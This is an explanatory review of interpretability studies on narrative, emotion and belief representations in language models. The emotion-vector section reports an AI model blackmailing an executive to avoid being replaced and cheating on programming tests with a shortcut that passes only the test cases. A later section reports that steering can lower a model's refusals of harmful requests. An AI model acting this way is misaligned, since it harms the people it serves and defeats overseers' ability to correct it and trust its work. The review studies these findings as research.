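### Stories or sentence endings?

Some of the selected features seem to have little to do with narrative. One Gemma feature is automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings", but its correlation with narrativity is 0.86, far above the threshold. Similar features appeared in GPT-2 and Llama.

The five-sentence format may be responsible. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 10 at each full stop and 0 everywhere else. In a fairy-tale passage of 100 tokens, its average is 5 × 10/100 = 0.5. In a contract passage of 250 tokens, it is 5 × 10/250 = 0.2. The feature would rank passages by sentence length, and if stories have shorter sentences than contracts, it would seem to track narrativity. Testing on the human-rated passages can't reveal the error because they also have five sentences. The test of added loss can't reveal it either, because damage at five full stops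 affects 5% of the tokens in the fairy tale but only 2% in the contract.

A feature may also respond to grammar that is common in narrative rather than to narrative itself. Piper and Bagga trained a classifier on parts of speech alone, without words or punctuation, and it separated narrative from non-narrative passages with an F1 score of 0.87. A feature for past-tense verbs or for "he" and "she" could therefore easily pass the threshold of 0.5. Piper and Bagga also warn users of the collection to control for genre.

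Gemma's failures fit the idea that the ablation removed features involved in ending sentences. Of four degenerate texts that Liu and colleagues picked at random, one was empty and the other three ran for 60 words or more without a full stop. Llama's degenerate texts instead repeated short, complete sentences.

Punctuation is unlikely to explain everything, though. About 23% of the descriptions contain the word "action", 16% "interaction" and 11% "character", and losing only full stops would not make a model start giving instructions for repairing a bicycle. Liu and colleagues could test how much punctuation matters by removing the punctuation features separately from the rest. They could also compare passages with similar grammar and sentence length but different narrativity, such as a past-tense description of the cave in the lantern story and an account of the rescue.

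### What the ablation says about mechanism

Liu and colleagues limit their causal claim to sets of components. They ablated thousands of units together because testing each one would have taken too much computation, so any one feature in a set might contribute nothing. The number of features is also a poor guide to the number of narrative concepts in the model, because every layer's SAE takes its input from the same residual stream, and a single piece of information can appear as a different feature at each of many layers.

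Little is known about how these features interact. Removing Gemma's three groups separately lowered the agency of stories by 2.48, 1.19 and 1.10 points. These drops add up to 4.77, but a story that starts at 3.80 can lose only 2.80 before reaching the bottom of the scale. The groups may have overlapping functions, the event and world features may supply information that the agency features depend on, or each removal may do some of the same general damage. Partly removing the groups in pairs, so that scores stay above the minimum, would help distinguish these possibilities.

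A clear effect from removing a set of components also doesn't establish what the set is for. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested five heads chosen for their role in a copying task. Removing them raised the loss on that task by 0.412, more than removing any of 1,000 random sets did. But it also raised the loss on arithmetic, and the difference between the two increases, 0.139, was within the normal range for random heads. Liu and colleagues have better evidence of specificity, since removing their features made the model worse on stories but not on science questions. However, their comparison with random sets leaves it unclear how much of this result comes from the features' content and how much from the amount removed.

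The study does not trace which components produce the narrative features or which later components use them. It also does not involve a projection, because Liu and colleagues ranked components individually by their correlation with a score. Gemma's selected features span about 97 directions per layer, while a PCA plot keeps two in total. A plot that separates stories from contracts might use some of the directions Gemma needs for storytelling, or it might separate them by sentence length. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate the plot's plane and check whether Gemma stops telling stories.

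## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Liu and colleagues judged their ablations mainly by how well the models still handled stories. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. The researchers also started with stories, but they tested the resulting directions on other kinds of behaviour, including blackmail and cheating on programming tasks.

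The directions count as a latent narrative finding because they track the emotions of characters in texts Claude reads or writes, even though nobody asks about those emotions. The researchers call the directions "local", meaning that they track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story and may return to Claude's own situation when the story ends.

### How stories define the vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes the recipe. There were 100 topics and 12 stories for each combination of emotion and topic, which makes 205,200 stories. The researchers ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the activations from the 50th token on. The vector for an emotion e is

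v_e = (average over stories about e) − (average over stories about the other emotions)

Since every emotion had the same topics, the subtraction should remove most of what is specific to a topic. The researchers then removed from each vector the principal components that account for half the variance in neutral dialogues.

PCA of the emotion vectors produced a structure resembling the valence-arousal model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports that the first component correlated with valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66. These correlations don't measure how much of the variance the two components explain. Most of what distinguishes "desperate" from "afraid" could lie in the other components.

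A model can produce this arrangement without tracking anyone's feelings. A *static word vector* is a fixed list of numbers for a word, calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz cites earlier work that recovered human ratings of valence and arousal from such vectors alone.

### Meaning or vocabulary?

Claude had to write the stories without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. This was meant to make the vectors reflect emotions instead of words, but the stories still contain related words. In Anthropic's example for "desperate", a man faces arrest, has lost his job, and his wife has left him. Barenholtz points out that many words in this story often occur near "desperate" in other texts.

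He tested how well such words distinguish emotions. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used stories about 12 emotions that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, had written under the same instructions. He represented each story by the average of its static word vectors, which discards word order and context, and otherwise followed Anthropic's method. On new topics, the resulting directions separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Using them to choose among the twelve emotions gave the right answer for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always guessing the most frequent emotion. Directions built only from the static vectors of the emotion names still reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

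Decoding an emotion from stories that never name it is therefore weak evidence that a model represents more than word associations. Barenholtz could not compare his vectors with Claude's on the same stories, so his result leaves open whether Claude's are better.

The results of Anthropic's second check are harder to explain by vocabulary, because the prompts differ only in a number. In one example, a user has taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers measured activation along the emotion vectors just before Claude's reply. As the dose rises, from 500 to 16,000 milligrams according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, activation along "afraid" increases and activation along "calm" decreases.

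Changing one number barely alters an average of word vectors, and Barenholtz agrees that his baseline can't address this test. The Tylenol example alone can't rule out a simpler link between large numbers and alarm, but a scenario in which a larger number is good news could.

### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

To test whether Claude uses the vectors, the researchers first measured its preferences between pairs of activities from a list of 64. The list included appealing activities and repugnant ones, such as helping to defraud elderly people. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with an emotion vector while Claude read an option also shifted its preference for that option, and vectors for pleasant emotions increased it.

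In the blackmail experiment, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The "desperate" vector first activates on the executive's pleading emails. It activates again while Claude reasons about its own deadline, and spikes when Claude decides to blackmail the executive.

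Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely does this. Steering with "desperate" increased the rate, and steering with "calm" reduced it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives a rate of 72% with "desperate" raised and "calm" suppressed, and 0% with the opposite steering. Anthropic describes the two vectors' effects separately. If the 72% comes from both changes together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

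In the programming experiment, Claude had to pass tests it couldn't pass honestly. One task asked for a function that sums a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Claude wrote a shortcut that exploited a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and worked only for them. The activation along "desperate" rose with each failed attempt and fell once the shortcut passed. Steering with "desperate" made such cheating more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common.

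These results go further than the steering experiments on Llama, where Bigelow and colleagues measured the same kind of rating they had used to train their probes. Anthropic derived its vectors from stories about characters' feelings and then measured their effect on an assistant's decisions, so the vectors could easily have had no effect.

The effect on cheating also does not require emotional language in the output. Suppressing the "calm" vector caused both cheating and outbursts in capital letters. Raising the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases Claude's written reasoning stayed composed. A vector that only made emotional words more likely would not explain this.

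The "desperate" vector may represent more than desperation. Desperate characters in stories often break rules or take drastic steps, and the man in Anthropic's example is facing arrest. If the vector also represents wrongdoing, that component alone could make blackmail more likely when the model is steered with the vector. Researchers could check this by extracting the vector from stories in which desperate characters do nothing drastic and repeating the experiment.

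### Controls, strength and ablation

Steering with other emotion vectors had different effects, which is some evidence that steering does more than disturb the model in a general way. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strengths Claude told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Anthropic's summary of the study doesn't report a test with random vectors, but the opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" make a purely random disturbance unlikely.

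The summary also doesn't compare the steering strengths with the vectors' normal range. The "desperate" spike shows that the direction is active when Claude decides to blackmail, but the natural spike could be much smaller than the added vector. To test whether natural levels are enough to make blackmail more common, researchers could measure the spike in runs where Claude blackmails without steering, then add the same amount in runs where it otherwise wouldn't.

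Anthropic's summary reports no ablation, which would set the activation along a direction such as "desperate" to 0. Steering in the negative direction is not a substitute, because it can make the activation negative. For example, subtracting 5 from an activation of 2 gives −3, which may push Claude towards an opposite state. Ablating "desperate" would show whether the blackmail in 22% of runs depends on that direction at all, or whether Claude would still blackmail for other reasons, such as a goal of avoiding replacement.

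The summary also doesn't identify which heads and MLPs write the vectors or which later ones read them. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* looks for the model components behind emotional expression. Its input texts contain no emotion words, so that differences in activations come from the emotion the researchers guide the model to express rather than from the texts.

### The argument over "functional emotions"

Anthropic calls the result "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble how people behave when they feel an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross accept that the representations influence what Claude writes but think the term is too strong. In their account, emotions function both to interpret a situation in context and to reorganise how a person processes everything else. For example, a frightened person's attention narrows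 and their decisions speed up for as long as the fear lasts.

They find partial support on interpretation, since the vectors respond to context. But they argue that one consistent vector per emotion looks more like the meaning of a word than an emotional state. In people, brain activity during the same emotion varies between individuals and occasions, and a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies did not find a specific region for each emotion.

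Averaging the activations from 1,200 stories about fear produces a vector however much those activations differ, so the vector's existence does not establish that Claude's activations are consistent. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to measure how closely the activations for individual stories follow the average.

On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross argue that every pass through the network has a fixed structure, so no emotion can reorganise it. The structure is fixed, but the attention inside it isn't. Leaving aside rescaling, a head decides how much token i attends to an earlier token j from the score

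(W_Q h_i)·(W_K h_j)

where W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training. Adding αv to h_i changes this score by

α(W_Q v)·(W_K h_j)

The change can differ from one earlier token to the next, so an emotion vector could shift attention towards, for example, the email about the deadline. Goldenberg and Gross present no measurements of Claude's attention. Researchers could record it with and without steering, and could measure decision speed by counting the words of reasoning Claude writes before it acts.

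They have a stronger case on duration, because Anthropic itself found that the vectors don't persistently track Claude's state. Activation along the "desperate" vector builds up over several failed attempts at a programming task, but Claude could be recalculating it each time from the failures in the text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reaches a similar middle position, that the evidence for emotion concepts in current models is stronger than the evidence for complete emotions.

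### Does the two-dimensional arrangement matter?

The argument about the term leaves open whether Claude uses the arrangement on the plot or only the separate vectors. Any emotion vector splits into three parts:

v = (part along valence) + (part along arousal) + (everything else)

Steering with the whole vector adds all three components. The preference experiment suggests that valence matters, since pleasant and unpleasant emotions had different effects. The blackmail experiment suggests that the part of the vector not captured by the plot matters too. "Desperate" and "nervous" are both unpleasant and energetic, so they should lie close together on the plot. But blackmail became more common when the researchers raised "desperate" and when they suppressed "nervous". If only the position on the plot mattered, the two vectors should have had similar effects.

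Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models along directions in the valence-arousal plane. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and subtracted the mean activation for neutral comments from the mean for each emotion to get a vector for each emotion. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. Then they combined the principal components of the emotion vectors into two directions that best predicted these ratings.

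To test the directions on other words, Sun and colleagues compared Llama's activations for 44,728 English words with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal direction explained about 5% of the variance in the ratings. They attribute the difference to the lack of context, since a single word conveys little about arousal.

Steering had the expected effects on the tone of Llama's texts. On a five-point scale, steering along the valence direction raised valence by up to 0.75 and lowered it by up to 0.73. Steering along the arousal direction raised arousal by up to 0.50, but steering towards positive valence raised it almost as much, by 0.49, so the effects of the two directions overlap.

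The arousal direction also affected whether Llama refused harmful requests:

| Strength along arousal | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% |
| +0.45 | about 5% |

The drop to 5% is hard to interpret because arousal steering at strength 0.45 made between 29% and 71% of Llama's outputs abnormal, depending on the test, compared with under 2% at strengths up to 0.20. The evidence from Qwen3-14B is cleaner. Its refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 67.0% at the highest strength, where only 0.5% of its outputs were abnormal.

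The random controls raise a different problem. Sun and colleagues tried random directions at right angles to the plane, fully random directions and random directions within the plane, and report that none had much effect. But a direction within the plane, at an angle θ to the valence axis, is

cos θ × valence + sin θ × arousal

In two thirds of the directions in the plane, the arousal component is at least half as long as the full vector, so steering along most random directions in the plane should have changed refusals. The valence component might cancel this effect in some cases, but probably not for every direction and test. The lack of change is hard to reconcile with the claim that the plane controls refusal, unless "in-plane" has a narrower meaning.

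### A shortcut through individual words

Sun and colleagues propose *lexical mediation* to explain the effect on refusals. Refusals usually begin with words like "I" or "can't", while helpful answers begin with words like "Here" or "Yes". If the two groups of words lie in different regions of the plane, steering could change the next word directly, and the rest of the answer would follow from that word.

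To test this, they chose 21 such words and recorded their logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, at the start of each answer. They then held the logits at these values for the rest of the answer:

| | Normal | 21 words held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% refused | 26.0% refused |
| Arousal at −0.10 | 90.0% refused | 44.0% refused |

Holding 21 random words fixed changed nothing. The 21 chosen words clearly matter for refusals, but the table doesn't support Sun and colleagues' further conclusion that steering works through them. Steering raised refusals by 3.5 percentage points normally and by 18 points with the chosen words held fixed. The effect may have survived because the recorded values already included the effect of steering on the first word.

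The words' positions only partly fit the explanation. On the plane, the average refusal word and the average compliance word are 0.023 apart in valence and about 0.007 apart in arousal. Steering along arousal had a stronger and more regular effect than steering along valence, which is the opposite of what should happen if steering acted directly on these words.

The plane also seems to be a secondary way to change refusal. An earlier study had found a direction that controls refusal much more strongly. Sun and colleagues measured the angle between that direction and the plane as 86.5°, so only about 6% of the direction's length lies in the plane. They suggest that models have several ways to change the same behaviour, including through the plane. They did not ablate the plane, so it isn't clear whether any of Llama's behaviour depends on it.

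### A circle or a V?

The two studies of open models report different shapes for the arrangement. Sun and colleagues describe a circle, as in Russell's model. Choi and Weber describe a V, with neutral at the bottom and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. They note that psychologists increasingly adopt the V, because strongly pleasant and unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense.

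Sun and colleagues measure circularity as the average distance of the emotions from the centre, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. They report 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. A perfect ring would give infinity, but points scattered evenly over a filled disc would give

(2/3) / √(1/18) ≈ 2.83

The Qwen models' values are therefore close to those of a disc with no ring. Sun and colleagues chose the axes to reproduce the ratings, so each emotion's position roughly matches its ratings, and any ring may come from the ratings.

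Choi and Weber asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments and trained a probe for each pair of emotions. They treated each probe's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions, then placed the emotions on a flat map that preserves these distances as well as possible. They did not fit the map's axes to human ratings of valence and arousal, but the map matched those ratings significantly in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

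These results aren't a latent narrative finding, because the models had to name the emotion. The researchers also kept only the comments that a model classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. The activations may therefore represent the answer the model was about to give as well as the emotion it had found in the text.

The flat map also leaves out most of the structure. Choi and Weber estimated how many dimensions the distances fill using the *participation ratio*:

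(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The result is 2 if two dimensions share all the variance equally. For Gemma's 20 emotions, which can fill at most 19 dimensions, it was about 17. This high value may partly reflect the choice of distance. Gemma's probes were over 90% accurate on average, and if every pair of emotions is almost equally far apart, the points must fill nearly all the available dimensions. Choi and Weber therefore claim only that valence and arousal stand out from a diffuse background.

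They also tested whether the V matters for steering, using LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct and the prompt "Write one sentence." They steered between anger and joy in two ways, directly and by way of neutral, at the bottom of the V. Three people rated 20 sentences per condition from 1 to 10:

| Steering | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Joy, via neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
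| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Anger, via neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Choi and Weber included no unsteered sentences, so the first row may be close to what the model writes without steering. The anger vector clearly had an effect, but it mostly produced garbled text in which about 40% of the recognisable words were expletives. They did not test a random vector for comparison.

The detour through neutral didn't make the angry sentences more coherent, but it was hardly a detour. If each vector were a difference in means, adding the two steps would give

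(neutral − joy) + (anger − neutral) = anger − joy

which is the direct vector. Choi and Weber used probe weights, so the sum was not exactly the same, but the intervention still added a fixed vector and did not follow a curve. A fair test would move the activations along the V in small steps, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for weekdays.

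## How a model tracks what story characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces what a character believes is in a container from the token where the model stores this information to the token where the model uses it. None of the studies of mood, events or emotion traces story information in this way.

Their stories follow a few templates. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt ends with a question, such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", and the word "Answer:". Here the correct answer is "coffee". If the question is about Carla and the bottle, the correct answer is "unknown", because the story doesn't say that she saw Bob fill it. Other versions add sentences about who can observe whom.

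Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models answered at least 88% of the questions correctly, with or without the sentences about observation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was used for the lantern plot, answered 72% correctly without these sentences and 31% with them, so it may not have the same mechanism.

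The structure that the model builds while reading the story counts as a latent narrative finding, but its answer to the question doesn't, because the prompt asks for that answer. At each token, the model can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at the story's tokens can't depend on the question that follows. They can depend on the instructions before the story, which tell the model to track each character's beliefs.

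### One story, token by token

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance, using what they call *ordering IDs*. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, regardless of their names. The model then uses these IDs in a *lookback*. It stores one copy of an ID, the *address*, at an earlier token with information it may use later, the *payload*. It stores another copy, the *pointer*, at a later token. In the attention score (W_Q h_i)·(W_K h_j), the pointer is part of h_i and the address is part of h_j. When they match, the score is high, and attention copies the payload to the later token.

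For the question about Carla's cup, the process in Llama-3-70B is as follows:

| Token | What it holds | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Bob", "bottle" | Character 1, object 1 | 20–34 |
| "Carla", "cup" | Character 2, object 2 | 20–34 |
| "beer" | Address: character 1, object 1. Payload: drink 1 | 33–38 |
| "coffee" | Address: character 2, object 2. Payload: drink 2 | 33–38 |
| "Carla", "cup" in the question | Copies of character 2 and object 2, which move on to the final colon | Up to 34 |
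| Final colon | Drink 2 | 34–52 |
| Final colon | The word "coffee" | After 56 |

The model retrieves the answer in two steps. In the *binding lookback*, the final colon has the pointer "character 2, object 2", which matches the address at "coffee", but the colon receives only the drink's number. In the *answer lookback*, that number becomes the pointer, and the colon retrieves the word "coffee".

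If the question combines Carla with the bottle, the pointer is "character 2, object 1", which matches neither address. The published algorithm covers only the two matching cases, so it doesn't explain how the model produces "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this procedure because they process a text without access to what comes next. Storing addresses next to useful information is easier than preparing an answer to every possible question.

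### Predicting the wrong answer

The algorithm predicts the effect of patching each of these tokens. To test these predictions, Prakash and colleagues patched one layer at a time, using 80 pairs of stories for each experiment.

They began with the final colon. In the original story above, the answer is "coffee". In the counterfactual story, the drinks are different and Carla fills her cup before Bob fills his bottle, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers patched the colon's vector from the counterfactual story into the original. If the vector already holds the answer as a word, the output should change to "tea". If it holds only "drink 1", later layers should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories.

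Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer". Patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so the model appears to look up the word between layers 52 and 56. Damage from the patch might also push the model towards the only other drink in the story, but that wouldn't explain why later patches produce "tea". A counterfactual story in which the answer is also the second drink would test this further, because the patch should then leave "coffee" unchanged.

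The two stories in the binding lookback test use the same words and differ only in the order of their two sentences. The answer is "coffee" in both. The researchers replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the other story, and did the same for "coffee". After this swap, "beer" carries the address "character 2, object 2", so the question about Carla and the cup should lead to "beer". The output did change to "beer", most reliably between layers 33 and 38. Each new vector came from the same word, so the change must come from information the model had added to the vectors.

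In a third experiment, the researchers patched the vectors at the story's characters and containers from a counterfactual with the opposite order. According to the algorithm, this changes both the addresses and the pointer, so they should still match and the answer should stay the same. Holding the vectors at the two drinks fixed as well means that only the pointer changes, so the answer should switch to the other drink. It did so between layers 20 and 34, and only when the drink vectors were held fixed. General damage from patching would not explain why the switch depends on holding them fixed.

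### Hypothesis first, subspace second

These patches replaced whole vectors. To find the directions that matter, Prakash and colleagues collected activations from 500 samples, applied SVD, and trained a mask to select some of the components. The training favoured components that produced the output predicted by the algorithm, and penalised masks that kept many components. Patching only the kept components had effects at the same layers as patching the whole vector.

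Prakash and colleagues started with a role in the model and used it to choose the components, regardless of how little variance these have. Researchers who start from a projection do the reverse and look for its role in the model afterwards, as Bigelow and colleagues did when they steered the story ratings.

Training towards a predicted output can also find directions that the model doesn't normally use, as the dispute over subspace patching showed. The whole-vector patches are therefore the strongest evidence, because they involve no training and gave the same results. Only these patches support the findings on the 405-billion-parameter Llama and on Qwen, because the subspace search required too much computation to repeat.

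The researchers also ran some of the patches on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about true and false beliefs. The effects appeared at similar layers, but the subspaces were very different from those in the restaurant stories. The model seems to use different directions in activation space to carry out the same procedure for different kinds of story. A plane that shows the structure clearly in one collection of stories may therefore not show it in another.

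The evidence about which components read the ordering IDs is weaker. Prakash and colleagues compared the subspaces with the weights of each attention head and found the best match in later layers, where the answer lookback takes place. This match doesn't show that the model depends on a particular head. *Mechanist* (2026) reports ablations of individual "belief heads" in Pythia models, but its task is to separate statements of belief from world knowledge, not to follow a story.

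### When one character watches another

Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should now believe the cup contains coffee, although he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback. The model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about observation and leaves an address there. The question and answer tokens receive a pointer, which the model uses to retrieve information about the character Bob can see.

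In the test, the original story says that the character can't observe the other one, so the answer is "unknown", and the counterfactual says that they can. Three patches produced this pattern:

- sentence about observation only: the answer changed at layers 10 to 23
- question and answer tokens only: the answer changed after layer 31
- both: the answer changed at every layer after 10

The researchers explain the gap between layers 24 and 31 as a mismatch, because patching only one side changes either the address or the pointer. But the gap could also arise without pointers if the model copied the information gradually over these layers, since a patch on one side would always miss the part that had already moved or the part still to come.

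The payload is uncertain too. When the researchers blocked attention from the sentence about observation to earlier sentences, the effect weakened in a way that suggests the payload is the ordering ID of the observed character. They call this speculation and say they can't settle it using stories with two characters. None of the three models reliably answered questions that involve observation when the stories had three characters. In stories without observation, Qwen used the same two lookbacks for three characters as for two.

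This part of the mechanism matters most for the claim about beliefs. Without it, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", and a model could answer by looking up who did what. Even with it, no character in the restaurant stories has a false belief, because each container is filled only once and a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. BigToM includes false beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues describe their evidence from it as preliminary.

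### Belief against reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. They propose that a *value slot* at the colour word holds the colour, and a *router* at the end of the question selects belief or reality.

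A linear probe on the colour word's activation perfectly classified whether the word belonged to the belief or to reality, as expected given that the word "believes" comes just before it. But when Steele and colleagues trained a subspace at the colour word to change answers about Anna's belief, patching it also changed answers about reality, 87% to 95% as strongly. The patches suggest that the model separates belief from reality later, rather than at the colour word as the probe alone would suggest. They don't exclude a use for the decodable information outside this subspace.

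To test the router, the researchers patched a few directions at the end of the question, using activations from a text about a different object in a different colour. In every case, a patch from a text about belief made the model answer with the colour Anna believed the object was, and a patch from a text about reality made it answer with the true colour. If the patch had carried a colour, the model should have given the colour from the other text, but it never did.

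They also ablated the router, a test missing from the work on lookbacks:

| Model | Correct about belief, before and after | Correct about reality, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Each column shows the results of ablating the router for that type of question. After the ablation, the models tended to give the other colour, whereas removing eight random directions had little effect. The result for OLMo is more convincing because Qwen made many mistakes even before the ablation.

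Steele and colleagues see the lookback as one of two ways to fill the value slot. If the text states what Anna believes, the model can store the colour directly. If the text states only what she saw, the model has to infer the belief, and they think it does this with a lookback. Consistent with this, changing which painter a character saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about what the character saw almost never changed a belief that the text had stated outright. A subspace trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, so the model seems to store both in the same place.

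These experiments share the main weakness of the restaurant stories, a reliance on a few templates with one-word answers. How the router relates to the pointers is also unclear, because the researchers patched the residual stream and did not test the attention scores.

The router may not be specific to beliefs. In three smaller models, Steele, Wen and Han (2026, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*) trained a subspace to select between reality and one other context, such as a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. They report that it also worked for the other contexts. A model may therefore use the same operation to separate Anna's belief from the facts and to separate what a painting shows from the room it hangs in.

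### More characters, longer texts

An approach that starts from a hypothesis can only distinguish between explanations that predict different results on its stories. Numbering the characters works well when there are two or three. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), which shares an author, Geiger, with the lookback study, tested up to 20 pairs in simple lists.

Their method separates three ways of finding an answer with a single patch. Take these two lists:

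- original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- counterfactual: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers patched the last token's vector from the counterfactual into the original, just before the model looks up the answer. The output shows what the vector contained:

| Mechanism | Information in the vector | Output |
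|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | "jam" |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann | "ale" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | "pie" |

In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the positional mechanism dominated only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's outputs, and many of the other outputs were near the right position but not at it. The model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there. A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.44 for a formula that used only the exact position and 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. The same mixture appeared in nine models from three families.

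Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the items. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost disappeared for items in the first half of the text, except the first item, and the lexical mechanism weakened. A novel has many more characters than the restaurant stories and far more text between their appearances, so ordering IDs alone are unlikely to explain how a model keeps track of them.

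The mixture also depends on training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while a model also trained on images relied mainly on matching content. Two models that give the same answers may therefore use different mechanisms.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Prakash and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined errors, using questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This question is easier than it looks if all four characters saw the cake move and knew that the others had seen it, because that one event determines the answer. The paper therefore used stories in which each added character changes which event determines the answer.

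When they had to answer directly, four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one character's belief and 20.0% on questions with four characters. Extended reasoning raised the four-character average to 60.5% on the prose versions of the stories.

The researchers blocked attention to single paragraphs in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B to find out which events the answers depended on. When a model was right, blocking the paragraph with the decisive event made its answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Blocking the paragraphs for shorter chains of characters, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks, had much smaller effects. Many wrong answers would have been right for a shorter chain. In 81% of these cases for one model and 90% for the other, blocking the paragraph for that shorter chain had the largest effect, so the models had retrieved real evidence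 from the story, but for a different question.

These results are consistent with a model retrieving earlier information when it is needed, but they don't test ordering IDs. Patching also showed that information about each character reaches the final token from that character's name without passing through the other characters' names. The models therefore don't seem to process the chain one character at a time, which may be why they so often stop at the wrong event.
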